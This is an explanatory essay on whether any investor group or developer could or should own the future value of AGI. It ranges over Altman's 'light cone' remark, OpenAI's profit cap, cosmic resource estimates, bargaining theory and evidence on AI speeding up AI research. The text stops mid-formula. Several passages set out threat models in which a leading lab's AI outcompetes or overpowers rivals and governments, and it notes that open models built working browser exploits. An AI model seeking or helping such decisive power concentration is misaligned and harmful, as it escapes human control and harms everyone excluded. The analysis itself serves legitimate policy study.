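# The "light cone" argument: should any person or group own the future value of AGI?

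## What the light cone argument says

The light cone argument is that no one group of investors should own the gains from artificial general intelligence (AGI), because those gains might amount to nearly everything of value that will ever exist. The name comes from a remark by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. He said that if OpenAI built AGI and tried to, maybe it could "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that this was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have".

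Altman was talking to Connie Loizos, the journalist behind StrictlyVC, a publication about venture capital. Lifeboat's *Sam Altman in conversation with StrictlyVC* (2023), a repost of the recording's description, places the interview after Altman had moved from president of Y Combinator, a startup incubator, to head of a "capped-profit" OpenAI. OpenAI had only recently announced the cap, in March 2019, when it said it would take investors' money through a for-profit arm, limit what they could earn, and pass the rest to the nonprofit in charge. Given this timing and the interviewer's focus on investors, the remark reads most naturally as a defence of that limit.

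The remark is often misdated to 2020. *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Whitmer and colleagues, 2025), an open letter about OpenAI's structure, gives that year, as does Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure*. But the letter's own note cites a YouTube recording posted on 18 May 2019, with the words at 45:34. The remark therefore dates from 2019, no later than 18 May, about two months after OpenAI announced the cap.

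### Three terms

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This threshold is about jobs, so a system could pass it by doing the work of accountants, programmers and chemists better than they do, while still being far from able to send anything to another star. Superintelligence is a stronger notion, meaning AI far more capable than any human or human organisation in almost every field.

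The term "light cone" comes from physics. Nothing travels faster than light, so an event can affect only the places and times that light leaving it could reach. If you draw space as a flat sheet and time as a line rising from it, those places and times form a cone. In the debate about AI, the phrase means everything that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever affect, which includes a great many galaxies.

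Altman's 2019 remark may have been a little exaggerated, but Amir Efrati of The Information later reported, citing one person who had heard Altman speak, that Altman had talked within OpenAI about colonising the light cone. In that account, superintelligence would make this possible by solving the problems of energy and physics that keep people on one planet. The 2019 remark skips this stage and goes straight from AGI to the universe. People who find that leap absurd may be using the narrower definition of AGI.

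### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument runs:

1. A developer that builds AGI might capture an enormous share of all future value.
2. No single group of investors may rightly hold that much.
3. So the people who set up the developer must arrange it in a way that prevents this.

"Capture" here means gaining possession or control, with or without a right to it. Step 1 is a claim about what could happen, and Altman hedged it heavily. The company could "maybe" do this, and only if it succeeded and tried. Step 2 is a moral judgement and step 3 is practical advice, so a critic can reject any one of the three and keep the others.

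Plenty of people reject step 1. In *The Commanding Heights*, Manidis and Roberts (2026) argue that the people who start a technological revolution seldom end up with the wealth from it. Gutenberg went insolvent, and the men who made the great railroad fortunes never built a locomotive. They write that new frontier models become commodities within months, while lasting wealth goes to whoever holds the positions that machine intelligence must pass through to be useful. If they are right, the model makers will not own the future, but the holders of these positions might, since Manidis and Roberts describe the positions as scarce and controllable and say that their holders "durably capture the gains". The light cone argument would then have to be addressed to those holders instead of the model makers.

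A commenter on the forum post *We're not getting the CEV of humanity even with aligned AI* expects no "first AGI" in any meaningful sense. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better.) The commenter also thinks that markets and regulation will do more than developers to shape what AI systems value. If there is no clear winner, nobody will be in a position to capture the future value of AGI.

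OpenAI has partly retreated from step 1. In a letter to employees that OpenAI (2025) published that May, Altman wrote that the capped structure made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but no longer did in a world of many great AGI companies. According to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, Altman told staff in October 2026 about a possible ending in which a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. The Chinese business site Huxiu, retelling the story in *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), gives the other two as an international inspectorate modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and a merger of the leading labs. Altman reportedly prefers the inspectorate and opposes the lone winner. The account rests on two unnamed people who knew about the meeting. If it is accurate, Altman presumably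 thinks a single firm could still win, since he opposes that outcome.

Rejecting step 2 while granting step 1 is less appealing, but it is coherent. Someone who thinks a fortune is rightful whenever its owner came by it honestly has no obvious reason to change their mind when the fortune reaches the size of a galaxy. The investors risked their money, and on this view they did nothing wrong if they cheated nobody.

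Step 3 needs more support than the first two steps give it. Governments could tax or regulate the winner afterwards, which would make the company's own articles matter much less. Altman (2026) moved some way towards this view in April, when he wrote on his blog that the democratic process must remain "more powerful than companies". Competition might also limit a company's power. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, credit competition with helping to "prevent a concentration of power". Finally, the limits a developer places on itself don't bind its rivals, so they protect nobody if a rival builds AGI first.

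### What "own" could mean

People who argue about owning the future often mean different things by it, and they slide between them without noticing.

The plainest meaning of owning AGI's future value is income, or a claim on the profits. This meaning also best fits a remark about investors. A limit on investors' returns affects only income.

Others mean the physical matter and energy beyond Earth. Landymore (2026), in *Least Delusional AI Investor Said He's Saving Money to Buy Entire Galaxies*, reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, the founder of the investment firm Situational Awareness, plans to buy galaxies. The headline mocks the plan by citing the speed of light. The legal assumption is at least as bold, because buying a galaxy requires a seller with title to it and somebody to enforce the sale.

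Owning the future can also mean controlling it, or having the power to decide what happens. Weinberg's *Anthropic's Elevator Problem* recounts that Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in OpenAI's rival Anthropic, repeated a friend's line that the people who will decide the world's future would "fit in an elevator". Altman's objection has moved closer to this meaning. In the April 2026 blog post, he compares the ambition to be the one who controls AGI to a "ring of power", and says the only remedy he can think of is to share the technology broadly and "for no one to have the ring".

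A cap on investors' returns can limit their share of the income from AGI and still leave a few people in control of it. Suppose investors put $10 billion into an AGI company on terms that let them take out at most $1 trillion, and the company goes on to earn $100 trillion. The investors receive 1 percent of the income. The other 99 percent goes to a nonprofit, whose board of nine people decides what to do with the money and with the AGI.

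Real arrangements also separate ownership from control. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, announced that its nonprofit would remain in control and hold equity worth about $130 billion, a minority stake. Most of the income can therefore go to people who do not, on paper, have control. Even full ownership of a company might not bring control over what its AI does. A reply to the forum post *On Owning Galaxies* argues that an AI may keep following its maker's published specification, and that a chief executive who wanted to rewrite the specification for personal ends would have to get past the alignment team, the shareholders and the government.

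Hedley and colleagues separate who gets the profits above the cap from who would own and control the AGI. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) also lists "democratization", which concerns power, separately from "universal prosperity", which concerns living standards. One sign that an arrangement is going wrong is that its defenders stop making this distinction, for example by naming a sum of money when asked who will decide.

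### Which group, and what would be wrong with it

"One group of investors" can also be read to cover more than investors. Hedley and colleagues read it narrowly. They would leave AGI with a nonprofit that has a legal duty to humanity, and they allow that the nonprofit might hand control to a governmental body. On this reading, the objection is to owners who hold shares and expect a return. But in the 2025 letter, Altman recalled that in OpenAI's early days many people around the company thought AI should be in the hands of "a few trusted people". It is hard to see why those few would be acceptable owners of everything just because they were not investors.

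The same worry applies to any single group. A state is one such group, whether it is the United States or China, and so are the owners of capital. Scott Alexander's blog post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* examines a forecast in which AI takes over all work, everyone's savings grow at the same rate, and today's wealth inequality lasts forever. In that forecast, people who start with nothing stay at the bottom, even though no single firm's investors win. The people alive today are also one group, which excludes everyone who will live later.

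In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett finds the preference for "human values" over "AI values" largely arbitrary from an impartial moral standpoint, and would give even AIs that do not share our values some control of the future. Most readers will not want to go that far, but anyone who relies on step 2 has to say how widely they would share control, and why. Objecting to investors because they want profit would not rule out a government capturing the light cone, while objecting to the size of the holding would rule out any group and leave a choice between everyone and no one.

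A holding can be wrong because it is unfair or because it is dangerous, and the two problems call for different remedies. OpenAI's Charter addresses both concerns, saying that the company will use its influence over AGI "for the benefit of all" and will avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". A company that kept all control and paid every person on Earth an equal dividend would remove much of the unfairness, but it could stop paying whenever it liked. A dozen rival companies, each strong enough to check the others, might prevent tyranny and still leave billions of people with nothing.

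Danger can also support either side of the argument. Someone who most fears a reckless race between labs might welcome a single leader that could stop the others. But Altman's ring comparison suggests that wanting to be the one in control "makes people do crazy things" long before anyone has captured anything.

### How the phrase came back to OpenAI

In 2025 OpenAI planned to move control of its business from the nonprofit to a for-profit company. Hedley and colleagues wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware to oppose the plan, and opened their explanation of AGI with Altman's remark. The signatories included Nobel laureates such as Geoffrey Hinton and Joseph Stiglitz, and *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025) reported that former OpenAI employees also signed. Their case does not depend on step 2. They accept in a note that a commercial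 company might, in principle, build AGI responsibly, but they object that OpenAI had bound itself to a higher standard and benefited from doing so. They use Altman's words as evidence of what the company used to profess.

OpenAI kept the nonprofit in charge but dropped its profit cap. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted Altman's old remark and added, "I guess Altman is okay with that now?" Mowshowitz bases the charge of theft on the claim that most of the money OpenAI might ever make lies in futures where its profits pass $1 trillion. That claim is more modest than saying OpenAI could capture the value of the literal universe, and he calls one estimate that would value the company at $30.9 trillion "deeply silly".

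The jibe is only partly fair. Altman's stated reason was that a single dominant developer no longer looked likely, and someone who gives up a premise can give up the conclusion without hypocrisy. But a limit on extreme returns is a kind of insurance against an extreme outcome, and people do not usually cancel insurance because the outcome has become less likely. A year after the cap was removed, Altman was still describing such an outcome to his staff.

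### The questions to ask, in order

Anyone judging an arrangement for owning AGI's gains can save effort by working through the questions below in order. If nobody could capture the light cone, for example, ordinary tax and competition policy may be enough, and there is little point in arguing at length about who deserves it.

1. What is there to own, and how much would a share of it be worth to the person who held it?
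2. Could one developer capture it, against rivals, suppliers and governments?
3. If no single developer could, would it pass to the owners of capital in general?
4. Would anyone's claim still hold once superintelligence exists, and who would enforce it?
5. Supposing that somebody could take it and keep it, could anyone be entitled to it?
6. Which instrument would share it, and does that instrument act on income, on resources or on control?

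## Estimating what there is to own and what a share is worth

Cosmic resources, meaning the matter and energy beyond Earth that an advanced civilisation could use, are vast but finite. Most of the galaxies that astronomers can see are already out of reach because space is expanding. Gravity holds the Milky Way and 54 neighbouring galaxies together in the Local Group, but everything outside the group is moving away at an accelerating rate. A remote galaxy would therefore keep receding, faster and faster, while anything sent from Earth travelled towards it.

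### How much is within reach

The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that nothing sent from Earth today, even at the speed of light, could ever reach a galaxy now more than 16.5 billion light years away. Less than 5 percent of the galaxies now visible are within that distance.

The limit comes from an infinite sum with a finite total. Let a(t) be the scale of space at time t, with today's scale set to 1. In a short time dt, light covers a distance c dt, but on a map of the galaxies as they stand today that counts as only c dt / a(t), because space has stretched in the meantime. The farthest that light can ever get on today's map is therefore

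D = ∫ c dt / a(t), from now to infinity.

If a(t) grows exponentially, as e^(Ht), the integral equals c/H. In the long run distances will double about every 12 billion years, which makes c/H roughly 17.3 billion light years. The true figure is a little lower because space is currently expanding at a faster proportional rate than it will in the long run.

All this assumes that dark energy, the unexplained cause of the acceleration, keeps the same density as space grows. When Ord wrote, measurements agreed with that to within about 10 percent. If dark energy faded enough for the acceleration to stop, the limit would disappear, though other civilisations would probably block our expansion eventually. If dark energy grew stronger, the expansion of space would tear apart galaxies and finally atoms.

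Ord counts about 20 billion galaxies within the limit, containing between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. The volume within reach falls with the cube of travel speed, so a ship that sustained 10 percent of light speed could reach only a thousandth of those galaxies.

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) considers a different case, in which a civilisation fires self-copying probes at every reachable galaxy and lets them coast. Coasting probes slow down relative to the galaxies they pass, so they don't get as far as ships that keep re-accelerating. The paper also counts only bright galaxies, and assumes less than half as many per unit volume as Ord does. With a 30-gram payload, even the design that uses the most energy needs only about six hours of the Sun's output for the launch, which the civilisation would collect with mirrors made from the planet Mercury. None of this technology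 exists yet, and a 500-tonne payload would raise the energy needed to 11,400 years of the Sun's output.

Dividing each estimate by a world population of about 8.3 billion gives a share per person.

| How the ships travel | Galaxies within reach | Galaxies per person |
|---|---|---|
| At light speed (Ord) | 20 billion | 2.4 |
| Launched at 99% of light speed, then coasting (Armstrong and Sandberg) | 4.13 billion | 0.5 |
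| Launched at 80%, then coasting (Armstrong and Sandberg) | 762 million | 0.09 |
| Launched at 50%, then coasting (Armstrong and Sandberg) | 116 million | 0.014 |
| At a steady 10% (from Ord's figures) | 20 million | 0.002 |

The top row is an upper limit because it leaves out everyone not yet born, counts a dwarf galaxy the same as a giant one, and assumes that aliens haven't already claimed any galaxies. Much of the matter may also be unusable, since 98 percent of it is dark matter or thin gas between galaxies. Even in the bottom row, each living person's share is at least 120 million stars.

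Most remote galaxies could never send anything of value back to an owner on Earth. A ship that goes more than halfway to the limit can't return or send a signal back from there. Only about 2 billion galaxies lie within the halfway distance, or one for every four people. The others would be worth something only to an owner who moved there, or who cared about what happened there without ever hearing of it.

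There is also little need to hurry. About three galaxies slip out of reach every year, which is only one part in 5 billion of the total. Spending a century negotiating over shares would lose one part in 50 million, far too little to support the claim that there is no time to agree on a division.

Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* estimated how many lives such resources could support. It considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the region around the Local Group, which Bostrom took to contain 10^13 stars. If each star supported 10 billion people, the region would hold 10^23 people at once. If computers could run human minds, he estimated, it could support about 10^38 lives every century. Ten billion people per star across Ord's whole range comes to between 10^31 and 10^33 people alive at the same time. Each would have one ten-billionth of a star, while an equal split among people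 living now, at Ord's upper limit, would give everyone at least 120 billion stars. The share per person therefore depends far more on who counts as a person than on how fast the ships travel.

Bostrom concluded that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should care much more about avoiding extinction than about settling space quickly, though his figures are often taken as a reason to rush. He estimated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. Ord estimates that a delay of 10 million years would lose about 0.2 percent of the galaxies we could otherwise reach.

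### What a share is worth to its owner

Owners who want different things will put very different values on the same galaxies. Economists describe this with a utility function, a formula for how much someone values what they have. Two simple utility functions cover most of the disagreement. Below, W₀ is a party's present wealth and W is its wealth afterwards.

- Logarithmic utility: U = ln(W / W₀)
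- Linear utility: U = W / W₀ − 1

Both formulas give 0 if nothing changes. With logarithmic utility, every doubling adds the same utility, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 matters as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. Each extra dollar adds the same utility if utility is linear, however much someone already has.

Suppose that cosmic resources would multiply a party's wealth by 10^20, and that failure would leave its wealth unchanged. For a party with logarithmic utility, taking everything is worth ln(10^20) = 46.05, and taking half is worth 45.36. It should therefore agree to give up half of the reachable universe if sharing raises its chance of success by 1.5 percent in relative terms, for example from 50 percent to 50.8 percent. A party with linear utility loses half the value when it gives up half the resources, so it should agree only if sharing doubles its chance. If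 it already rates its chance above 50 percent, no improvement can be enough.

The size of the sacrifice matters too, and the calculation becomes less friendly to sharing when there are many people to share with.

| Share the party keeps | Logarithmic value of success | Rise in the chance of success needed, logarithmic | Rise needed, linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 45.36 | 1.5% | 2 times |
| A tenth | 43.75 | 5.3% | 10 times |
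| A hundredth | 41.45 | 11.1% | 100 times |
| One person's equal share among 8.3 billion | 23.21 | 98% | 8.3 billion times |

The last row is for a single person who might otherwise take everything. Even with logarithmic utility, this person should turn down a guaranteed equal share if they think their chance of getting everything is better than 50.4 percent. On the same assumptions, a government acting for 340 million citizens needs a relative rise of only about 7 percent, because those citizens would get about 4 percent of an equal division anyway. Logarithmic utility therefore gives rival governments a strong reason to share with each other, but gives a person who might take everything a much weaker reason to share with everyone.

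The figure of 10^20 is a round number, but its exact size hardly matters to the logarithmic party. Ord puts humanity's power use at about 12 trillion watts. The Sun alone gives out some 3 × 10^13 times as much, and all the stars within reach together give out about 3 × 10^33 times as much. The rise that justifies giving up half is 2.3 percent with the first multiple in place of 10^20, and 0.9 percent with the second. For a linear party, moving from the first multiple to the second makes the prize 10^20 times larger.

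### Drexler's case for sharing

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, based his argument for cooperation on logarithmic utility. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), he calls a range of futures in which every party sees very large gains "Paretotopia". The word comes from the economist Vilfredo Pareto, after whom economists named the "Pareto improvement", a change that leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off.

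His example has two parties dividing a fixed stock of resources. Suppose each holds half, and one later seizes 90 percent of the total. If the total has grown by 50 percent, the other party's holding falls from 50 percent of the original stock to 15 percent, so it has a strong reason to fight. If the total has grown a thousandfold, the other party still ends up with 200 times what it had.

Growth also shrinks the relative gain from taking more than a fair share. After growth of 50 percent, a fair half is worth 0.41 to a party with logarithmic utility and a 90 percent share is worth 0.99, so taking the larger share more than doubles the gain. After thousandfold growth the values are 6.91 and 7.50, so the larger share adds less than a tenth. Trying to take it would then be a mistake if it lowered the party's chance of success by more than about 8 percent. Drexler thinks the danger of conflict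 is easily large enough for that, and says that if you fight over the resources, "you don't get much if you win".

He is relaxed about the inequality that would remain. In his sketch, the billionaires are still the richest and build starships, while the world's poor have only orbital spacecraft.

Drexler himself raises some of the objections to this. His later article, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, stresses that the parties must in effect face one decision about the whole expansion. Seventeen successive rises of 50 percent also multiply the total about a thousandfold, but a government that bargains over each rise separately will be tempted to grab a larger share every time. The parties must also believe the expansion is coming. A government that expects ordinary economic growth will go on competing for territory in the South China Sea, even if that later looks foolish.

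In the same article, Drexler admits that the argument is weaker for people who want status or power over others, because a larger total can't put two people in first place. He hopes that defensive technology could keep a party with fewer resources safe from a party with more, but he leaves the details for another time. His argument depends on them, because a government that fears conquest will want more than its rival however rich both become.

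The logarithmic formula probably understates his case in one respect. Most people would try much harder to double a $100,000 income than a $100 million windfall, but the formula treats the two doublings as equal. If satisfaction levels off this quickly, a selfish person who gives up half of an enormous gain loses almost no satisfaction.

### When more resources buy more life

The most serious objection to Drexler is that owning more galaxies could make a person's life longer as well as more comfortable. A second mansion adds less to a life than the first did, but a second thousand years might be worth as much as the first thousand. If the length of a life depends on the energy available to sustain it, someone with one galaxy might live only a thousandth as long as someone with a thousand galaxies, purely because of how shares were handed out around the time AGI arrived. That would be a great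 loss, even though both would live for an extremely long time by present standards.

There is a physical basis for this. The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman argued in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000) that in a universe with constant dark energy, every civilisation's days are numbered. Any owner is therefore spending from a finite stock. For computers, including any that might run minds, Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information at kT ln 2, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. An owner with energy E can then erase at most

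N = E / (kT ln 2)

bits. Waiting for the universe to cool makes T smaller and N larger. In about 500 billion years the same energy might allow a trillion times as much computation, though Ord notes that other researchers question this and that hardware might fail first. But cooling helps every owner by the same factor. Someone with a thousand times the energy can still do a thousand times the computation.

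The argument is weaker for a single human life. Dropping matter into a black hole could release about 5.7 percent of the matter's mass as energy. For one star of half the Sun's mass, that would be about 5 × 10^45 joules, enough to power a 100-watt human body for more than 10^36 years if nothing were lost in storage. Krauss and Starkman mention that the possible instability of matter may impose an earlier limit. If all matter decays after a certain time, the owner of a thousand galaxies can't outlive the owner of one star.

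The argument is stronger if people want to think faster, build larger minds or make copies of themselves. It is also strong for anyone who wants as much happiness in the universe as possible, since twice the energy supports twice as many happy lives. This is awkward for Drexler, because a selfish person who wants a long and pleasant life should be fairly easy to satisfy with a few stars, while an idealist who wants to maximize happiness should, by the linear formula, hold out for every galaxy.

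Researchers disagree about how common linear preferences would be. *Convergence and Compromise*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, accepts that selfish wants usually level off quickly but argues that they don't have to. Somebody might value 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000, or collect galaxies for their own sake. Today's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which at a 5 percent return would bring in $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that income. If their wants were nearly satisfied, one might expect them to give away more. Forethought rightly treats this as weak evidence, since keeping a fortune doesn't show that someone would risk it for a larger one.

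Whether a powerful party will agree to share depends on what that party wants, which is a separate question from how much an ordinary person loses by getting a small share. That loss depends on what the person could have done with more. A ruler might be content with one galaxy and take a thousand anyway, and people who would have used the others to live would lose a great deal. If years of life rise in proportion to resources, unequal shares move years from one person to another without changing the total. The objection to unequal shares is then about fairness between people, which can't be judged by adding up everyone's years.

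### Bargaining with someone who wants everything

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests that the United States might promise to share the benefits of superintelligence with China, because a certain 80 percent of a very large pie is much better than an 80 percent chance of all of it. With logarithmic utility and the 10^20 multiple, this is right by a wide margin: the guaranteed share has a utility of 45.8, and the gamble 36.8. With linear utility, the two options are worth almost the same. Someone designing an agreement therefore has to find out which kind of utility each party has, and the party's public statements may not help much. It is a bad sign if a party describes its needs as modest but turns down a large guaranteed share.

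Linear parties can still have reasons to compromise. If two of them are equally matched, each values a guaranteed half as much as an even chance of everything, so any damage from a fight makes the half the better option. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues more generally that parties with different values can both expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything. *Convergence and Compromise* gives an example in which people with ordinary ideas of a good life might keep the Milky Way, while those who want the greatest total happiness take every other galaxy. Each group would get nearly everything it hoped for.

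Compromise can even work among people who all have linear preferences. In an example from Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, everyone values simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as a good they all care about. Suppose a million such people each have one unit of resources. Each could use it on self-simulations and get a value of 1,000. If they all produce the common good instead, each gets a value of 1,000,000, because everyone benefits from all million units.

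That is a thousandfold improvement with no diminishing returns, but it needs a good that everyone wants, and linear preferences alone don't guarantee that one exists. Each person would also gain by cheating. Someone who secretly goes back to making self-simulations gets 1,000 from them and loses only 1 from the common good, so the agreement will hold only if somebody can enforce it.

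## Judging whether one developer could capture it

An agreement to share AGI's future value matters only if someone might otherwise take all of it, and the most likely candidate is the company that builds AGI first. The leading AI companies are now only months apart, so one of them could capture that value only if some process turned its short lead into one that nobody could close.

### How a small lead could become everything

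The usual account of that process has four steps, each with its own condition.

1. AI speeds up AI research. It has to do the work that holds progress back, such as choosing which experiments to run, and not just the work that was already quick.
2. The lead widens. Rivals must be unable to rent, copy or steal the same speed-up soon enough to keep pace.
3. The leader outcompetes or overpowers the rest. Better AI has to turn into control of markets, or into force, before rivals, chip suppliers or governments can stop it.
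4. The leader's owners hold the proceeds. Courts have to keep enforcing the shareholders' rights, and the AI has to respect them.

The probability of the whole chain is the product of each step's probability, given that the earlier steps have happened. If each of four steps has a 50 percent chance, the probability of all four happening is about 6 percent. Today's companies are a poor guide to the chance that a developer could overpower everyone else, because that developer would be years ahead of its rivals.

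Whether the lead widens depends on who gets the speed-up, and when. Suppose one developer is three months ahead, and AI then doubles its research pace while its rival's pace stays the same. A year later, the leader is ahead by 15 months of work at the old pace. If the rival speeds up at the same moment, perhaps by renting the leader's own model, the gap is still three months of work at the old pace, which the rival can now do in six weeks.

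In an intermediate case, each company speeds up only when its own AI gets good enough. The rival stays three months behind, but those three months may come to contain what would have been years of progress at the old pace. A gap of a few months can therefore look harmless until quite late.

### What innovators usually keep

The best-known evidence against capture comes from the economist William Nordhaus. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), he estimated that innovators in the United States received about 2.2 percent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Buyers got most of the rest through lower prices.

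Nordhaus used figures for all American business except farming. In his model, an innovation makes something cheaper to produce, and the innovator keeps part of the saving as extra profit until rivals compete it away. He compared productivity growth, which reflects how far costs fell, with profits above the normal return on capital, which reflect how much of the saving firms kept. He concluded that innovators keep about 7 percent of the gain at first and that this share shrinks by about 20 percent a year.

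A simplified sum shows how those two numbers produce such a low total. If the benefit to society is the same every year, and r is the rate at which we discount future years, then

innovator's share = 0.07 × r / (r + 0.20).

With a discount rate of 9 percent, the innovator's share of the value is 2.2 percent. With a rate of 3 percent, it is only 0.9 percent, because the lower rate gives more weight to distant years, when the innovator gets almost nothing. Over the very long run, innovators therefore usually capture even less than the well-known 2.2 percent suggests.

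Now suppose AGI doubles world output, adding about $120 trillion a year, and its developer does as well as Nordhaus's average innovator.

| Years after AGI | Developer's share of the gain | Developer's extra profit that year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | $8.4 trillion |
| 5 | 2.3% | $2.8 trillion |
| 10 | 0.75% | $0.9 trillion |
| 20 | 0.08% | $0.1 trillion |

A steady 2.2 percent would be $2.6 trillion a year, about 40 times the $65 billion in annualised revenue that Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, credited to Anthropic in August. Nordhaus's figure is therefore a reason to doubt that one company would take nearly everything. But a company that took 2.2 percent could still be the richest in history, and 2.2 percent of the galaxies within reach would be 440 million.

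The figure has limits as a forecast. It averages over a great many innovations, many of which nobody could have owned, so it doesn't show that a few firms kept a far larger share. It also depends heavily on what counts as a normal return on capital, because the extra profits are small compared with ordinary ones. The data stop in 2001, before the largest internet companies did most of their growing.

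The most important limit is that Nordhaus studied firms that sell things. A company that sent its own ships to other galaxies would have no customers, so price competition would not make it share what it found there.

### Why value passes to users, and when it would stop

Competition limits a developer's earnings to roughly the value of its lead. Suppose an AI does a job worth $100 to a customer and uses $1 of computing. With no rival, the developer can charge almost $100. If a rival offers an older model whose work is worth $80 and charges only its $1 computing cost, the customer would gain $79 by choosing the rival, so the leader can charge at most $21. If the rival's work were worth only $5, the leader could charge $96.

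Actual prices have been closer to the first case. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol, one of its cheaper models, in November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) rated it level with the company's earlier top model, at about 15 percent of the cost per task. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) placed the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, three points behind the leader at 60 percent of the price. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, also expects competition from open models to keep prices below what the work is worth.

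This would stop if the leader kept its best AI in-house and used it, for example, to design drugs or trade on its own account. The public would then benefit only as far as those drugs and trades faced competition. Rivals might also lose the ability to copy the leader, either because the important know-how stays secret or because a government forbids copying. Mozilla notes that Washington debated a ban on open-weight models this summer and decided against it. Such a ban might well make AI safer, but it would also remove one of the main things holding prices down.

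### The "many AGI companies" reply

Altman said he dropped the profit cap because the world now had many AGI companies and not one dominant effort, in effect denying that the lead would widen. In his May 2025 letter, which OpenAI published, he mentions Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI as other AGI labs.

On the public evidence, he has been right so far. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Later that month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) placed OpenAI's newest model alongside it at the top. Google is close behind. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart 2026) reported that its Gemini 4 Argon was level with an Anthropic model from the previous generation.

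Which developer leads also depends on the task. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's model set a record in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's by three points on software. A high score doesn't yet let a company replace everyone else's workers. Hong gave six leading models real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

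Open-weight models are not far behind either. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the best open-weight models available on 3 December and measures how long before that date a proprietary model first reached the same score. The lag was 93 days for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for the best American one, Amazon's Ergo. Lags measured at each model's release have shown no steady trend since 2024: 71 days for Llama 3.1, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

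The gap is wider in cybersecurity, the skill that bears most directly on overpowering rivals. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag there at six to seven months. But in a test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model in Barry's ranking, still built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

Altman's reply has two weaknesses. "Many" is a generous word for three leading companies, and their revenues are diverging. Todd calculated in May that Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. If the two had started with equal revenue, Anthropic would have about three quarters of the combined total after one year and nearly nine tenths after two. These rates can't last long, since three more years of tenfold growth would take Anthropic's annual revenue from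 $65 billion to $65 trillion, over half of today's world output. But a company that grew tenfold a year for even two years would look much more like a dominant effort.

The other weakness of public rankings is that they leave out unreleased models. Raschka allows that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the case that Anthropic's progress has sped up depends on its internal models, because the public ones alone could fit a steady pace with one jump. Rivals have unreleased models too, so the private gap may be no larger than the public one, but outsiders can't tell.

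### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence that AI speeds up AI research comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, where they had access to internal data and conducted about fifteen interviews. They estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up.

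That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other labs' models are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The 1.4 figure could mean that Anthropic is pulling away from the other labs. METR also suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

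Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks the finding is more dramatic than it sounds. Progress comes from bigger training runs as well as better algorithms, so doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Better algorithms in turn depend on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra (2026) estimates roughly ten times in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, with a lot of uncertainty. If such gains compound, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

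Others give AI less of the credit. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45.

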